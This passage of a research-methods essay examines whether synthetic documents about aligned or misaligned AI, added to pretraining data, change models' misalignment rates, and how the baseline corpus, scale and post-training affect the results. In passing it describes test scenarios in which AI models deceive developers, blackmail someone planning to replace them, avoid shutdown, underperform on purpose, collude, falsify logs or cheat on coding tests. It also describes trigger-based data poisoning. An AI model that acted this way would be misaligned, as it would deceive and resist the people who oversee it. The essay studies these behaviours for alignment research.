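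The choice of measure also affects how valuable the content filter looks. Filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the article scenarios by 13.8 points without aligned documents and by 5.0 points with them, from 9.2% to 4.2%. Tice and colleagues call the smaller benefit marginal and doubt that it justifies filtering at scale. But it removes more than half of the remaining misaligned answers, which might matter to a developer who worries about rare, serious failures. The stronger argument for Tice and colleagues' view is that the difference nearly disappears after post-training, when the rates are 12.4% and 10.6% with the "AI assistant" prompt.

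### How much depends on single runs

Each rate in the table comes from one training run, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. The comparison between baselines uses four models, so if σ is again the standard deviation between runs, the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 2σ. For the article scenarios with documents throughout training, the effects differ by 8.8 points, which is at least twice that standard deviation only if σ is 2.2 points or less. For the textbook scenarios, they differ by 16 points, so σ can be as large as 4 points.

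The odds ratios are even more fragile. On the article scenarios, the ratio suggests a larger effect on filtered text, but the two ratios would match if the filtered model with aligned documents had a rate of 5.3% instead of 4.2%. The published standard error for that model is about 1 point, and it covers only variation between prompts. On the textbook scenarios, the ratios would match if the same model's rate were 2.6% instead of 4.0%. So these figures don't establish that the documents have a larger effect on one baseline than on the other. After post-training, with the "AI assistant" prompt, the order on the article scenarios reverses, with odds ratios of 0.20 on unfiltered text and 0.26 on filtered text.

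The reversal after continued pretraining rests on a difference of 1.9 points on one set of scenarios and 0.9 on the other. For the larger difference to be twice the noise, σ would have to be below 0.7 points. σ may well be that small for models scoring so close to zero, but nobody has measured it. The two sets of scenarios agree, but this is only weak support for the reversal because both were used to test the same pair of models.

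### When a model answers at chance

Suppose a model guesses on a share *g* of the scenarios, and on the rest picks the misaligned action at a rate *m*. If its guesses are evenly divided between the two answers, its misalignment rate is

*g*/2 + (1 − *g*) × *m*

A rate of 45% could come from a model that never guesses and has an *m* of 45%, or from one that guesses on 80% of the scenarios and picks the misaligned action in a quarter of the others. Both get the same score, although only the second doesn't understand most of the questions.

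A low rate is easier to interpret because it limits how much the model could have guessed. Guessing on a fraction *g* of scenarios adds *g*/2 to the rate, so *g* can't be more than twice the observed rate. The base model with aligned documents, at 9%, guessed on at most 18% of the article scenarios, while the control, at 45%, could have guessed on up to 90%. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the documents teaching the model what the scenarios were about. That can't be the whole explanation, because misaligned documents about the same scenarios, added at the end of training, raised the rate to 74%.

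Removing text about AI could plausibly make models guess more, and a personality test provides some evidence that it did. Tice and colleagues gave their base models TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions that measure the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness, and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one question, a person asks an AI whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback. Two of the four answers show a high level of the trait and two show a low level, so a model that guesses shows a high level half the time.

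The model trained on filtered text scored higher on the Dark Triad traits than the unfiltered control. Tice and colleagues suggest that its answers moved towards chance because it has "a poor understanding" of how an AI system should behave, not because removing discussion of AI made it more manipulative and callous. Its scores on the Big Five traits were also closer to chance, which fits their explanation, since a more manipulative and callous character would not explain why every trait moved towards 50%.

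They describe the Big Five result as a sign of "a neutral prior" about the behaviour of AI systems, which is slightly different from poor understanding. The test can't distinguish a model that doesn't understand what the question implies about an AI from one with a neutral prior, which understands the question but has no particular expectation about how an AI would answer.

Ignorance cannot easily explain all of the filtered model's results either. Its rate on the misalignment scenarios was 31%, further from chance than the control's 45%. Perhaps those scenarios describe the AI's situation in enough detail for a model to rely on ordinary moral sense, while the TRAIT questions mostly just tell it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues also suspect that the filtered model knows little about why an AI might deceive its developers. If so, it might choose the misaligned action less often because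 it does not see what the action would achieve, rather than because it prefers not to take it.

Guessing helps a model less on tests that require it to produce something than on tests that require it to choose an answer. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Before any fine-tuning on Python 4 code, models that hadn't been trained on documents about the language followed none of the four rules tested, while their largest model followed them 76% of the time after training on such documents. On a two-option quiz, a model without that training would have scored around 50% by guessing.

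### When missing text makes a model harder to correct

A quality filter might also change how a model responds to later training, even if the base model scores well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built DCLM, tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture.

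The team then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful language and with steering, which, as the model generates text, shifts some of its internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models whose training data was 10% 4chan. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

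| Treatment | ToxiGen prompts, C4 only | ToxiGen prompts, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

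Without any treatment, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic on both sets of prompts than the model trained on clean text, but it was the less toxic of the two after every treatment.

The advantage is a little smaller than it appears in the table, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about the same damage as strong steering of the clean one. Under those treatments, the 4chan model scores 8 against the clean model's 20 on ToxiGen, but 14 against 13 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The DPO result is more convincing, because the two models were almost equally good at predicting text afterwards. The benefit from steering was greatest at around 10% 4chan text.

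Li and colleagues think that a model trained on toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which later training can suppress without disturbing much else. In their toy model, which had more patterns to learn than internal dimensions, the representation of a rare pattern overlapped heavily with those of other patterns, but the overlap shrank as examples of the rare pattern became more common. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations were about one percentage point more accurate at recognising toxic text when 25% of the model's training data came from 4chan. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognising toxic text.

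If text about misbehaving AIs works in the same way, removing it might make the base model look better and the finished assistant worse, so a filtered baseline could mislead researchers about the sign of an effect. A model might also respond weakly to alignment training because it lacks the concepts the training relies on, rather than because the training is ineffective. Tice and colleagues cite this research as a possible explanation for why the model they trained on misaligned documents throughout did better than the control after post-training.

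In their experiments, changing the system prompt from "You are an AI assistant" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the article scenarios from 41.0% to 33.5%, and the filtered model's from 31.4% to 27.7%. The odds ratios are 0.72 and 0.84, so the unfiltered model responded more to the change even after allowing for its higher starting rate. The textbook scenarios show the same pattern. This is suggestive at best, because there was only one run of each model. The unfiltered model also still had the higher rate under both prompts.

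A clearer concept of a bad behaviour might also make it easier to train a model to adopt that behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) studies this in an artificial world in which each task has an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned versions in pretraining, trained the models to give the aligned versions, and then fine-tuned them on a narrow set of misaligned examples. For an easy task, the pretraining share made little difference to how widely the misalignment spread. For the hardest task, the spread seemed to depend on whether the misaligned version had appeared in pretraining. If a corpus lacks a kind of bad behaviour, that behaviour might therefore be harder for a model to learn later, as well as harder to train away.

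The comparison with toxicity has other limits. Researchers can score toxic language automatically and find a direction for steering, both of which are harder for politely worded deception. The results were best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text, far more than any likely share of stories about misbehaving AIs. The models were also small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and those given more 4chan text were trained on more tokens in total. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other traits that matter for alignment.

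### Tests that leave room for a difference

Before training a second model, researchers should run the planned test on the control. If the control almost never takes the misaligned action, they can write harder scenarios, in which that action is more tempting or its harm less obvious. They should not just keep the existing scenarios on which the control does badly, because some of those scores will be bad by chance and the control will tend to do better on a retest even without an intervention. Using a different model to choose the scenarios avoids this problem.

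A graded test is better still, because two models that both behave well when little is at stake may differ considerably at higher stakes. Baines and colleagues set the crews' prices so that the control chose the fair crew and the cheapest crew about equally often. They could then raise the fair crew's price and see at what price a model abandoned the charter. A test of AI conduct could likewise vary how much the AI gains from deceiving its developers, or how likely they are to notice.

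Minder and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the test's difficulty and the model's ability. On a test of moral dilemmas for AIs, inserting first-person comments throughout pretraining raised the score over the control by only about 2 points for their smaller models, but by 18 points for their larger ones, which were trained on five times as much text. A team that trained only the smaller models might have concluded that the comments had no effect on how models handle such dilemmas. On a harder subset of their test of constitution-following, the advantage of early over late comments grew from about 7 points at the smaller scale to 14 at the larger, while on the full test it hardly changed.

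Researchers can also record the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. If they only count answers, a model that favours the aligned action by 51% to 49% scores the same as one that favours it by 99% to 1%. Probabilities can reveal a change that is too small to alter any answer. Minder and colleagues used them because their models often hedged or refused when allowed to write freely.

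Probabilities also help to separate a disposition from a habit of picking answers by position. Let *d* be the log-odds of the model choosing the misaligned action if position didn't matter, and *b* the amount that being listed first adds to an answer's log-odds. The log-odds of the misaligned action are then *d* + *b* when it comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second, so averaging the two cancels the bias and leaves *d*. If we only count answers, a bias larger than the disposition hides it completely. The cancellation is exact only if the bias adds to the log-odds in this way, and researchers should check that the model doesn't put most of its probability on something other than the two answers.

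If the model writes its own answers, the test should count failures to answer separately. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and one of these models chose the cheapest crew in 92% of test cases. After fine-tuning that included some examples openly favouring the cheapest crew, this fell to 62%. The other 38% of its answers could not be parsed, and it never chose the fair crew. Without a separate count, it would look as though encouraging the behaviour had made it rarer.

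### Checking that the test and the model can respond

When an intervention seems to have no effect, researchers can check whether the test would have detected one by running it on a positive control, a model they have altered in a way they expect to change the score. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, which earlier research had shown to cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. Misalignment rates rose substantially, so the scenarios can detect at least some kinds of misalignment. Their base models' rates on the article scenarios ranged from 0.9% to 74%, so the test could also register rates well above and below the baseline's 45%.

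A positive control can also help explain a null result. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues tested, with 4 billion parameters, followed the charter about as rarely as its control, no matter how many charter documents it was trained on. But when they fine-tuned it on examples that openly favoured the charter, it followed the charter about 95% of the time. So the model could do the task and the test could detect the change, but the documents alone had no visible effect on a model of this size. Fine-tuning is a strong intervention, though, and a test that detects its effect could still miss a weaker one. A milder positive control, such as fine-tuning on a small number of examples, gives a better idea of the smallest effect the test can detect.

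When a model scores near 50%, researchers also need to know whether it understands the subject. Baines and colleagues wrote 14 multiple-choice questions on each of the charter's seven rules, without asking the model to assign any crews. A similar quiz for a model trained on filtered text could include questions about what it means to copy a model's weights, why developers test a system before release, or what an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown might do. General ability tests aren't a substitute, since the filtered and unfiltered models of Tice and colleagues both scored 53% on MMLU after post-training, although the filtered model had been trained on far less text about AI.

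Passing the quiz rules out ignorance but is weak evidence of how a model will behave. Two of the charter models gave nearly identical answers to questions about the rules, yet one followed the charter in 90% of test cases and the other in 13%. If a model fails the quiz, researchers can teach it the missing facts with documents that don't recommend either kind of conduct, then repeat the test. If the score moves away from 50%, the original score was probably due to ignorance.

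Finally, a paper should report the rates themselves, the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio, and the researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results. Odds ratios need particular care when a rate is near zero, because a small error in the rate can change them a lot. If the true rate behind the 0.9% in the table were up to half a point higher or lower, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.018. Reporting the rates lets readers see how close to the floor the models were and make the comparison that suits their own question.

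## Judging whether a result carries over to commercial training mixtures

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, the commercial developers who describe their training data say they filter web pages for quality, but some keep much more than the top tenth. This partly supports the common objection that results from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM may not apply to the models people use because commercial developers filter less strictly. These developers also combine web pages with code, academic papers, synthetic text and other material. Their pages are much newer than DCLM's, which probably matters more for an experiment on AI discourse than the strictness of the filter.

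### How strictly developers filter web text

The fullest account comes from a non-profit developer, the Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its training mixture, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. The team scored each page with a classifier modelled on DCLM's, adding chatbot conversations to the examples of good text. It then divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, so it could repeat the better tiers more often. About a third of the web pages left after cleaning and deduplication (3.15 billion of 9.67 billion) contributed to the mixture, compared with a tenth for DCLM.

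NVIDIA sorts web pages in a similar way for its language models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a report on another model trained on NVIDIA's dataset, explains that the dataset combines classifiers for educational value and informativeness to place each page in one of five tiers. NVIDIA used only the top three tiers for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It gives better sources proportionally more weight, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

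Some developers are stricter. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) starts from NVIDIA's tiers but repeats the best pages and leaves out the medium tier. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses two fine-tuned language models as filters and calls the result strict. By contrast, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) sets its thresholds for Korean text to remove clearly poor pages, not to keep only the best. A baseline corpus therefore has no single commercial level of filtering to match.

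Developers of very large models have a reason to filter less strictly than DCLM does. They train on 20 or 30 trillion tokens, so they would need more than five passes over DCLM's 3.8 trillion, and the benefit of repetition falls off after about four. To get more data, they can loosen the filter, rewrite good pages or add other sources, and NVIDIA does all three.

Large enough models, trained for long enough, may do better without data filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool and on five filtered versions of the same text. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text became the best at predicting held-out text after enough passes over the data. The strictest version, filtered like DCLM, had only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on it had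 to repeat it many times.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could overtake text cleaned with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ training operations. That is about 150,000 times the compute used for NVIDIA's largest recent model, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, counting only the parameters active for each token. On this projection, developers have little reason to abandon filtering soon. The results also concern how well a model predicts text, and a looser filter might affect its dispositions quite differently.

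### What else the mixtures contain

Web pages may make up less than half of a commercial mixture. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, of which about 46% were filtered and synthetic web text. The share was about 49% in the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% in the last 5 trillion. The rest includes code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic and legal text, material in 11 languages other than English, Reddit posts, and questions and answers in the style of post-training data.

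Other developers report using similar data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SKT, describes 8.2 trillion tokens that include books, code and synthetic text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on more than 32 trillion tokens and prioritizing scientific papers and technical reports when choosing long documents. In Dolma 3, academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens, and code makes up 6.9% after the team repeated it about three times.

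These extra sources can undo some of a web filter's effects. NVIDIA's Reddit data, for instance, may bring back argumentative forum writing that FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to remove. NVIDIA also added multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with written-out reasoning, to its pretraining data. A model trained on these questions has already been trained to choose the better action before anyone adds documents about aligned AI, so it might score well enough on a test of dispositions that the documents could raise its score only a little.

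Newer web pages are likely to make a larger difference. DCLM contains no snapshots from after 2022. Dolma 3's snapshots run to the end of 2024, *Nemotron 3 Nano* used snapshots up to mid-2025, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* used pages up to October 2025. These mixtures cover years in which the public used chatbots, argued about them and read news reports of their misbehaviour. They probably contain more AI discourse than DCLM, and of a different kind, because much of it describes real assistants instead of imagined robots.

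OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their leading models. They don't publish their quality-filter cut-offs, the shares of web text, code and books, or how much licensed and synthetic text they use. Even in a research post about changing a model's training data, OpenAI describes the original data only as "standard pretraining". Outsiders can't calculate how much AI discourse such a model was trained on, so they have to test whether a conclusion holds across a range of plausible mixtures.

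### How much text the added documents compete with

Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of documents about aligned AI to 500 billion tokens of DCLM. Their content filter flagged 9.3% of DCLM, or 46.5 billion tokens. If all of that was AI discourse, the added documents made up 5 / (5 + 46.5), or 9.7%, of the text about AI. In a mixture of the same size with three times as much AI discourse, or 139.5 billion tokens, their share would fall to 3.5%. A developer would need to add 15 billion tokens of these documents to restore the original share.

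However, much of the flagged text isn't about AI. If only a fifth of it is, the added documents made up 35% of the AI discourse in DCLM and would make up 15% in the mixture with three times as much AI discourse. The factor of three is only an illustration, but researchers could replace it with a measurement by running the same content filter and hand check on Dolma 3, which is public.

Whether this dilution matters depends on how a model combines what it has read. Suppose that its misalignment rate *R* on the article scenarios depends only on *s*, the added documents' share of all the text that influences its answers. The base model had a rate of 44.7% without the documents, and of 4.2% when the team added them to text from which it had removed most AI discourse. If we treat these as the rates at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, then

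*R* = 44.7 × (1 − *s*) + 4.2 × *s*

With a share of 9.7%, this formula predicts a rate of 41% for the model trained on ordinary DCLM plus the documents. The actual rate was 9.2%, which the formula gives only if the share is about 88%. The 5 billion added tokens had as much influence as if the filter had flagged only 0.7 billion tokens of existing text, about 1.5% of what it did flag. Perhaps very little of DCLM describes how an AI behaves in a dilemma, or perhaps the added documents had much more influence per token because they closely resembled the test.

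We can use this estimate to compare two assumptions about a larger or more AI-heavy corpus. In the table, the team always adds 5 billion tokens. The fourth column assumes that the rate depends on the documents' share of the corpus, and the last column assumes that it depends on their number.

| Baseline corpus | Flagged text, at most | Added documents' share of text about AI, at least | Misalignment rate if share matters | Misalignment rate if number matters |
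|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 500 billion tokens | 46.5 billion | 9.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Same size, three times the AI discourse | 139.5 billion | 3.5% | 16% | 9% |
| 20 trillion tokens, as much AI discourse per token as DCLM | 1,860 billion | 0.3% | 39% | 9% |

Tripling the AI discourse moderately weakens the effect under the first assumption, while moving to a commercial-sized corpus almost eliminates it. These are rough figures for base models, derived from single training runs, and they don't account for the likelihood that more AI discourse would also change the control's rate.

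### Whether the share or the number of documents matters

Tice and colleagues do not settle whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a larger model. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set to give a model a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. If the same held for dispositions, a developer could ignore the dilution in the table.

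But poisoning is an easier case, because the attacker usually ties the behaviour to a rare trigger phrase, and nothing else in the corpus teaches the model a different response to that phrase. Documents about aligned AI have to compete with all the other text about AI in the corpus.

The first-person comments used by Minder and colleagues are closer to poisoning in this respect, because each follows a special marker that ordinary text doesn't contain. A corpus full of stories about sinister robots would not directly contradict what the model learns to write after that marker. Results from this method may therefore carry over to a different baseline corpus better than results from documents about "AI systems" in general. The published experiments don't show whether they do, because the two groups used different methods on different corpora.

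The effect also depends on when the documents are added, which complicates calculations based on totals. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding 500 million tokens only in midtraining lowered the base model's misalignment rate as much as adding 5.5 billion throughout training. The rates also levelled off early in midtraining, and the team suggests that fewer documents might have been enough. A developer could therefore add documents near the end of training, when even a modest number can make up a fair share of the text.

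The number of tokens required depends on the length of the stage. One per cent of Olmo 3's midtraining is a billion tokens, while one per cent of Nemotron 3 Ultra's final 5 trillion is 50 billion. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, generating 50 billion tokens would cost about $25,000, a trivial sum for a large developer. Making them varied would be harder. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) warns that text which largely reformulates existing information may become harmful over long training runs, and 50 billion tokens written from the same 2,671 scenarios could well have that problem.

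### OpenAI's test on a commercial model

OpenAI's March 2026 experiment is the closest thing to a direct test on a commercial mixture. It compared three models, about the size of o4-mini, that differed only in whether they had trained on Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, their misaligned documents, or neither. Each set had 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens), and the researchers mixed in no other text.

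Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. Afterwards, the three models did about equally well on hard science questions and programming problems, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the other results.

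On Tice and colleagues' two-choice scenarios, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out textbook scenarios. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had, which left less room for improvement.

The results were different on the seven chat tests, which measured, among other things, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to blackmail a person who plans to replace the model. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on the test of concern for human well-being. Both models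 did substantially better than the control on these two tests.

The researchers also ran agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over several steps. Some, from the safety group Apollo Research, check for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others are coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents behaved best on two tests, one about colluding with other agents and one about falsifying logs, and worst on a test about checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

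OpenAI calls these early negative results. The documents influenced answers to questions that closely resembled them, but the difference between training on good and bad examples mostly disappeared on less similar tests. Further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour on all the chat tests except blackmail, and the researchers conclude that it had more influence than the documents.

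### Why the test does not isolate the baseline corpus

OpenAI changed nearly everything else as well as the training mixture, so we can't conclude that the documents work on DCLM but fail on a commercial mixture.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini, which OpenAI has not disclosed |
| Baseline corpus | Mostly DCLM | Undisclosed |
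| Documents added | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens |
| When added | During pretraining, midtraining or a short final stage | In a separate stage after pretraining |
| Share of the text at that point | 1%, or half in the final stage | All of it |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preference pairs, including safety examples | Example answers and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
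| Tests | Two-choice scenarios and personality questions | The same scenarios, chat tests and agentic tests |

One variant tested by Tice and colleagues helps narrow this down because it is fairly close to OpenAI's procedure in quantity and timing. They gave finished base models 500 million tokens of the documents. After post-training, the model given aligned documents chose the misaligned action in 14% of the article scenarios, compared with 41% for the control and 48% for the model given misaligned documents. Adding this many tokens this late can therefore have a large effect on choices in the two-choice scenarios, at least in a smaller model with lighter post-training.

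OpenAI found an effect on those scenarios too, so the two studies agree where their tests overlap. The main difference is that OpenAI also ran chat and agentic tests, which a 6.9-billion-parameter model couldn't have handled. The weak results on those tests might have nothing to do with the baseline corpus. Tice and colleagues might have found just as little if they could have run them on their DCLM models.

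The personality test by Tice and colleagues offers some support for this. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed its Big Five traits. The researchers conclude that documents about high-stakes dilemmas may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality. Post-training then removed most of the differences between the models. So there were signs of poor generalisation on DCLM before OpenAI tried the documents on a commercial model.

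The dose and the kind of document remain possible explanations. OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens may be too few, that adding documents earlier might produce more lasting effects, and that demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of a model's rules might work better than fictional scenarios. They also point out that training on such documents could make a model better at recognising a test, in which case a higher score would not mean better behaviour elsewhere. Measuring how much the baseline corpus contributes would require training models of the same size on DCLM and on a mixture like Dolma 3, then treating both identically.

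### Whether effects grow with scale

The experiments by Minder and colleagues suggest that tests on small models can understate an effect. On moral dilemmas that never appeared in training, their first-person comments outperformed the control by about 2 points with the smaller model and 18 with the larger.

Their baseline corpus was a sample of Dolma 3, which is closer to a commercial mixture than DCLM because it includes academic papers, code and web pages from as late as 2024. The result is therefore encouraging for anyone hoping to change a commercial model's dispositions. But the result doesn't show that the broader mixture helped, because the team didn't try the comments on DCLM.

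The growth with scale could also come from greater ability, longer training or the larger number of comments. The larger model had nearly twice as many parameters and five times as much training text, so training it took about nine times as much compute. Comments made up a roughly constant share of the text, so the larger model was also trained on about five times as many of them. If the number of comments caused the growth, the result would be weak evidence about a much bigger corpus to which a developer added no more comments.

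The effect of scale also differed between behaviours. On the dilemmas, the advantage of including comments throughout pretraining rather than only in the final stage grew from about 4 points at the smaller size to 19 at the larger, where final-stage comments alone didn't improve choices at all. On jailbreaks, final-stage comments worked at least as well as comments throughout pretraining at both sizes.

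That last result is relevant to OpenAI's test, which added its documents only after pretraining, perhaps too late to affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But the two interventions are very different, and the larger of Minder and colleagues' two models is tiny by commercial standards. We can't tell from two model sizes whether the improvement continues to grow, levels off or reverses as compute increases another thousandfold. Minder and colleagues describe testing at larger scale as the most important next step.

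### How much post-training removes

Commercial models get far more post-training than any model in the DCLM experiments. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 4 billion tokens of conversations, then trained them on preference pairs for five hours on six processors. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, safety and chat tasks, trained more than ten specialist models, and then transferred their skills to the main model. Some laboratories now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to sources that Minder and colleagues cite.

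The content of post-training may matter as much as its length. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and have little to do with deception or power-seeking. A commercial developer might well train against deception and power-seeking directly. The control model would then improve, and the benefit of the added documents could shrink even if post-training erased nothing the other model had learned from them.

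Minder and colleagues found that post-training can also determine whether an effect of pretraining appears. Their comments improved choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training conversations came from a similar source and expressed the same character. When the team used the original answers from public datasets instead, the advantage disappeared. A developer that added such comments to its pretraining text but kept its usual post-training might therefore see much less benefit.

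Once the two stages matched, the effect persisted when the team varied the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60%. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened it, but the models with early comments kept their lead, and mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of the loss. The team did not test reinforcement learning and lists whether the effect would survive it as an open problem.

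A much smaller study shows that an effect can disappear quickly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta pretrained on its own undisclosed mixture. The researchers trained it on a few thousand synthetic documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. They chose this value partly because ordinary training data rarely covers it, so the documents had less to compete with than documents about AI safety would.

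The main comparison started from the version of Llama that Meta had already trained as an assistant. One copy was trained on the documents and another on questions with compassionate answers, and both were then scored on 26 questions about animal welfare. The table shows both copies' scores as training continued on unrelated instructions.

| Further training examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
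|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents began with a 36-point advantage over the other model, but had lost it after 5,000 examples of further training, a tiny amount by commercial standards. The size of the initial advantage is hard to interpret because the model trained on documents had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other from only 0.19 million. The loss of the advantage is easier to interpret because both models had the same further training.

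Another comparison in the study used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density generated by the same process. The animal documents raised the animal welfare score by 11 points over this control. They also made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and that effect survived instruction training. So the study found both fast forgetting and a lasting effect on something the researchers hadn't trained directly.

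The fast forgetting conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose aligned documents still had a large effect after more than 2 million conversations. The researchers suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also started from a base model in a separate experiment, and ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion scores.

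The amount of training is at least as plausible a cause. A few million tokens trained into a small set of added weights may be much easier to overwrite than billions of tokens trained into the whole network. The type of post-training mattered too, since reinforcement learning from an AI's ratings did not reduce the compassion scores the way instruction training did. Llama's pretraining mixture could also have contributed, but the researchers didn't test the same documents on a model trained on DCLM.

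## Choosing which runs to pay for and what to report

Whether to test the same documents on more than one baseline corpus depends mainly on budget. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 GPU-hours from pretraining through post-training, or $35,000 at an assumed $1.75 per GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $60,000, so it helps to plan in GPU-hours and convert to dollars at the end.

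The total isn't broken down by stage, but we can estimate the split from token counts. Pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning used about 554 billion tokens, which works out at 36 hours per billion.

| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion | 18,000 | $31,500 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | 1,800 | $3,150 |
| Post-training | 4 billion, plus preference pairs | 200 | $350 |
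| Continued pretraining (optional) | 1 billion | 36 | $63 |

Pretraining accounts for nine tenths of the cost, so a design is much cheaper if several models can share it.

### Three designs and their prices

The simplest design is a control and a treated model trained on one corpus. A full crossing uses two corpora, one quality-filtered and one less filtered, with a control and a treated model trained on each. FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb are a good pair because they went through the same cleaning and differ only in the educational filter. A late crossing also has four models, but the control and treated models for each corpus start from the same checkpoint and differ only in midtraining or continued pretraining.

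| Design | Calculation | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus, control and treatment | 2 × 20,000 | 40,000 | $70,000 |
| Full crossing | 4 × 20,000 | 80,000 | $140,000 |
| Late crossing, documents added in midtraining | 2 × 18,000 + 4 × 2,000 | 44,000 | $77,000 |
| Late crossing, documents added in continued pretraining | 2 × 19,800 + 4 × 236 | 40,500 | $71,000 |

These prices are for one seed per cell. They include continued pretraining for the controls, preferably on placebo documents.

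Researchers who use only one corpus can estimate the documents' effect with that corpus, but they can't tell whether the quality filter made the effect larger or smaller, however many seeds they train.

A full crossing gives the documents' effect with each corpus, the filter's own effect on the misalignment rate, and the interaction between the two. It doesn't show which feature of the filter is responsible. If the documents work better with FineWeb-Edu, the filter may have removed competing stories about AI, or the model may have learned more from cleaner text and understood the scenarios better. A comprehension quiz would help separate these explanations. Results might also differ with a third corpus.

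A late crossing costs almost the same as the one-corpus design and measures the interaction, but only for documents added late in training. The arm pretrained on the less filtered corpus also needs less filtered text in midtraining. Tice and colleagues used DCLM and ClimbMix for that stage, and if both arms finished on such selective text, the experiment would test only the pretraining filter.

Laboratories can save more by reusing published models. Tice and colleagues have released theirs, including a control and a model with aligned documents that share a DCLM checkpoint. A laboratory could apply their recipe to text from DCLM's pool that hasn't been through the classifier, and train only the less filtered half of the crossing. That would take 18,000 + 2 × 2,000 = 22,000 hours, or $38,500. The new corpus would need the same cleaning and deduplication as the old one, or the comparison would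 mix the effects of those steps with the effect of the filter.

### What late insertion gives up

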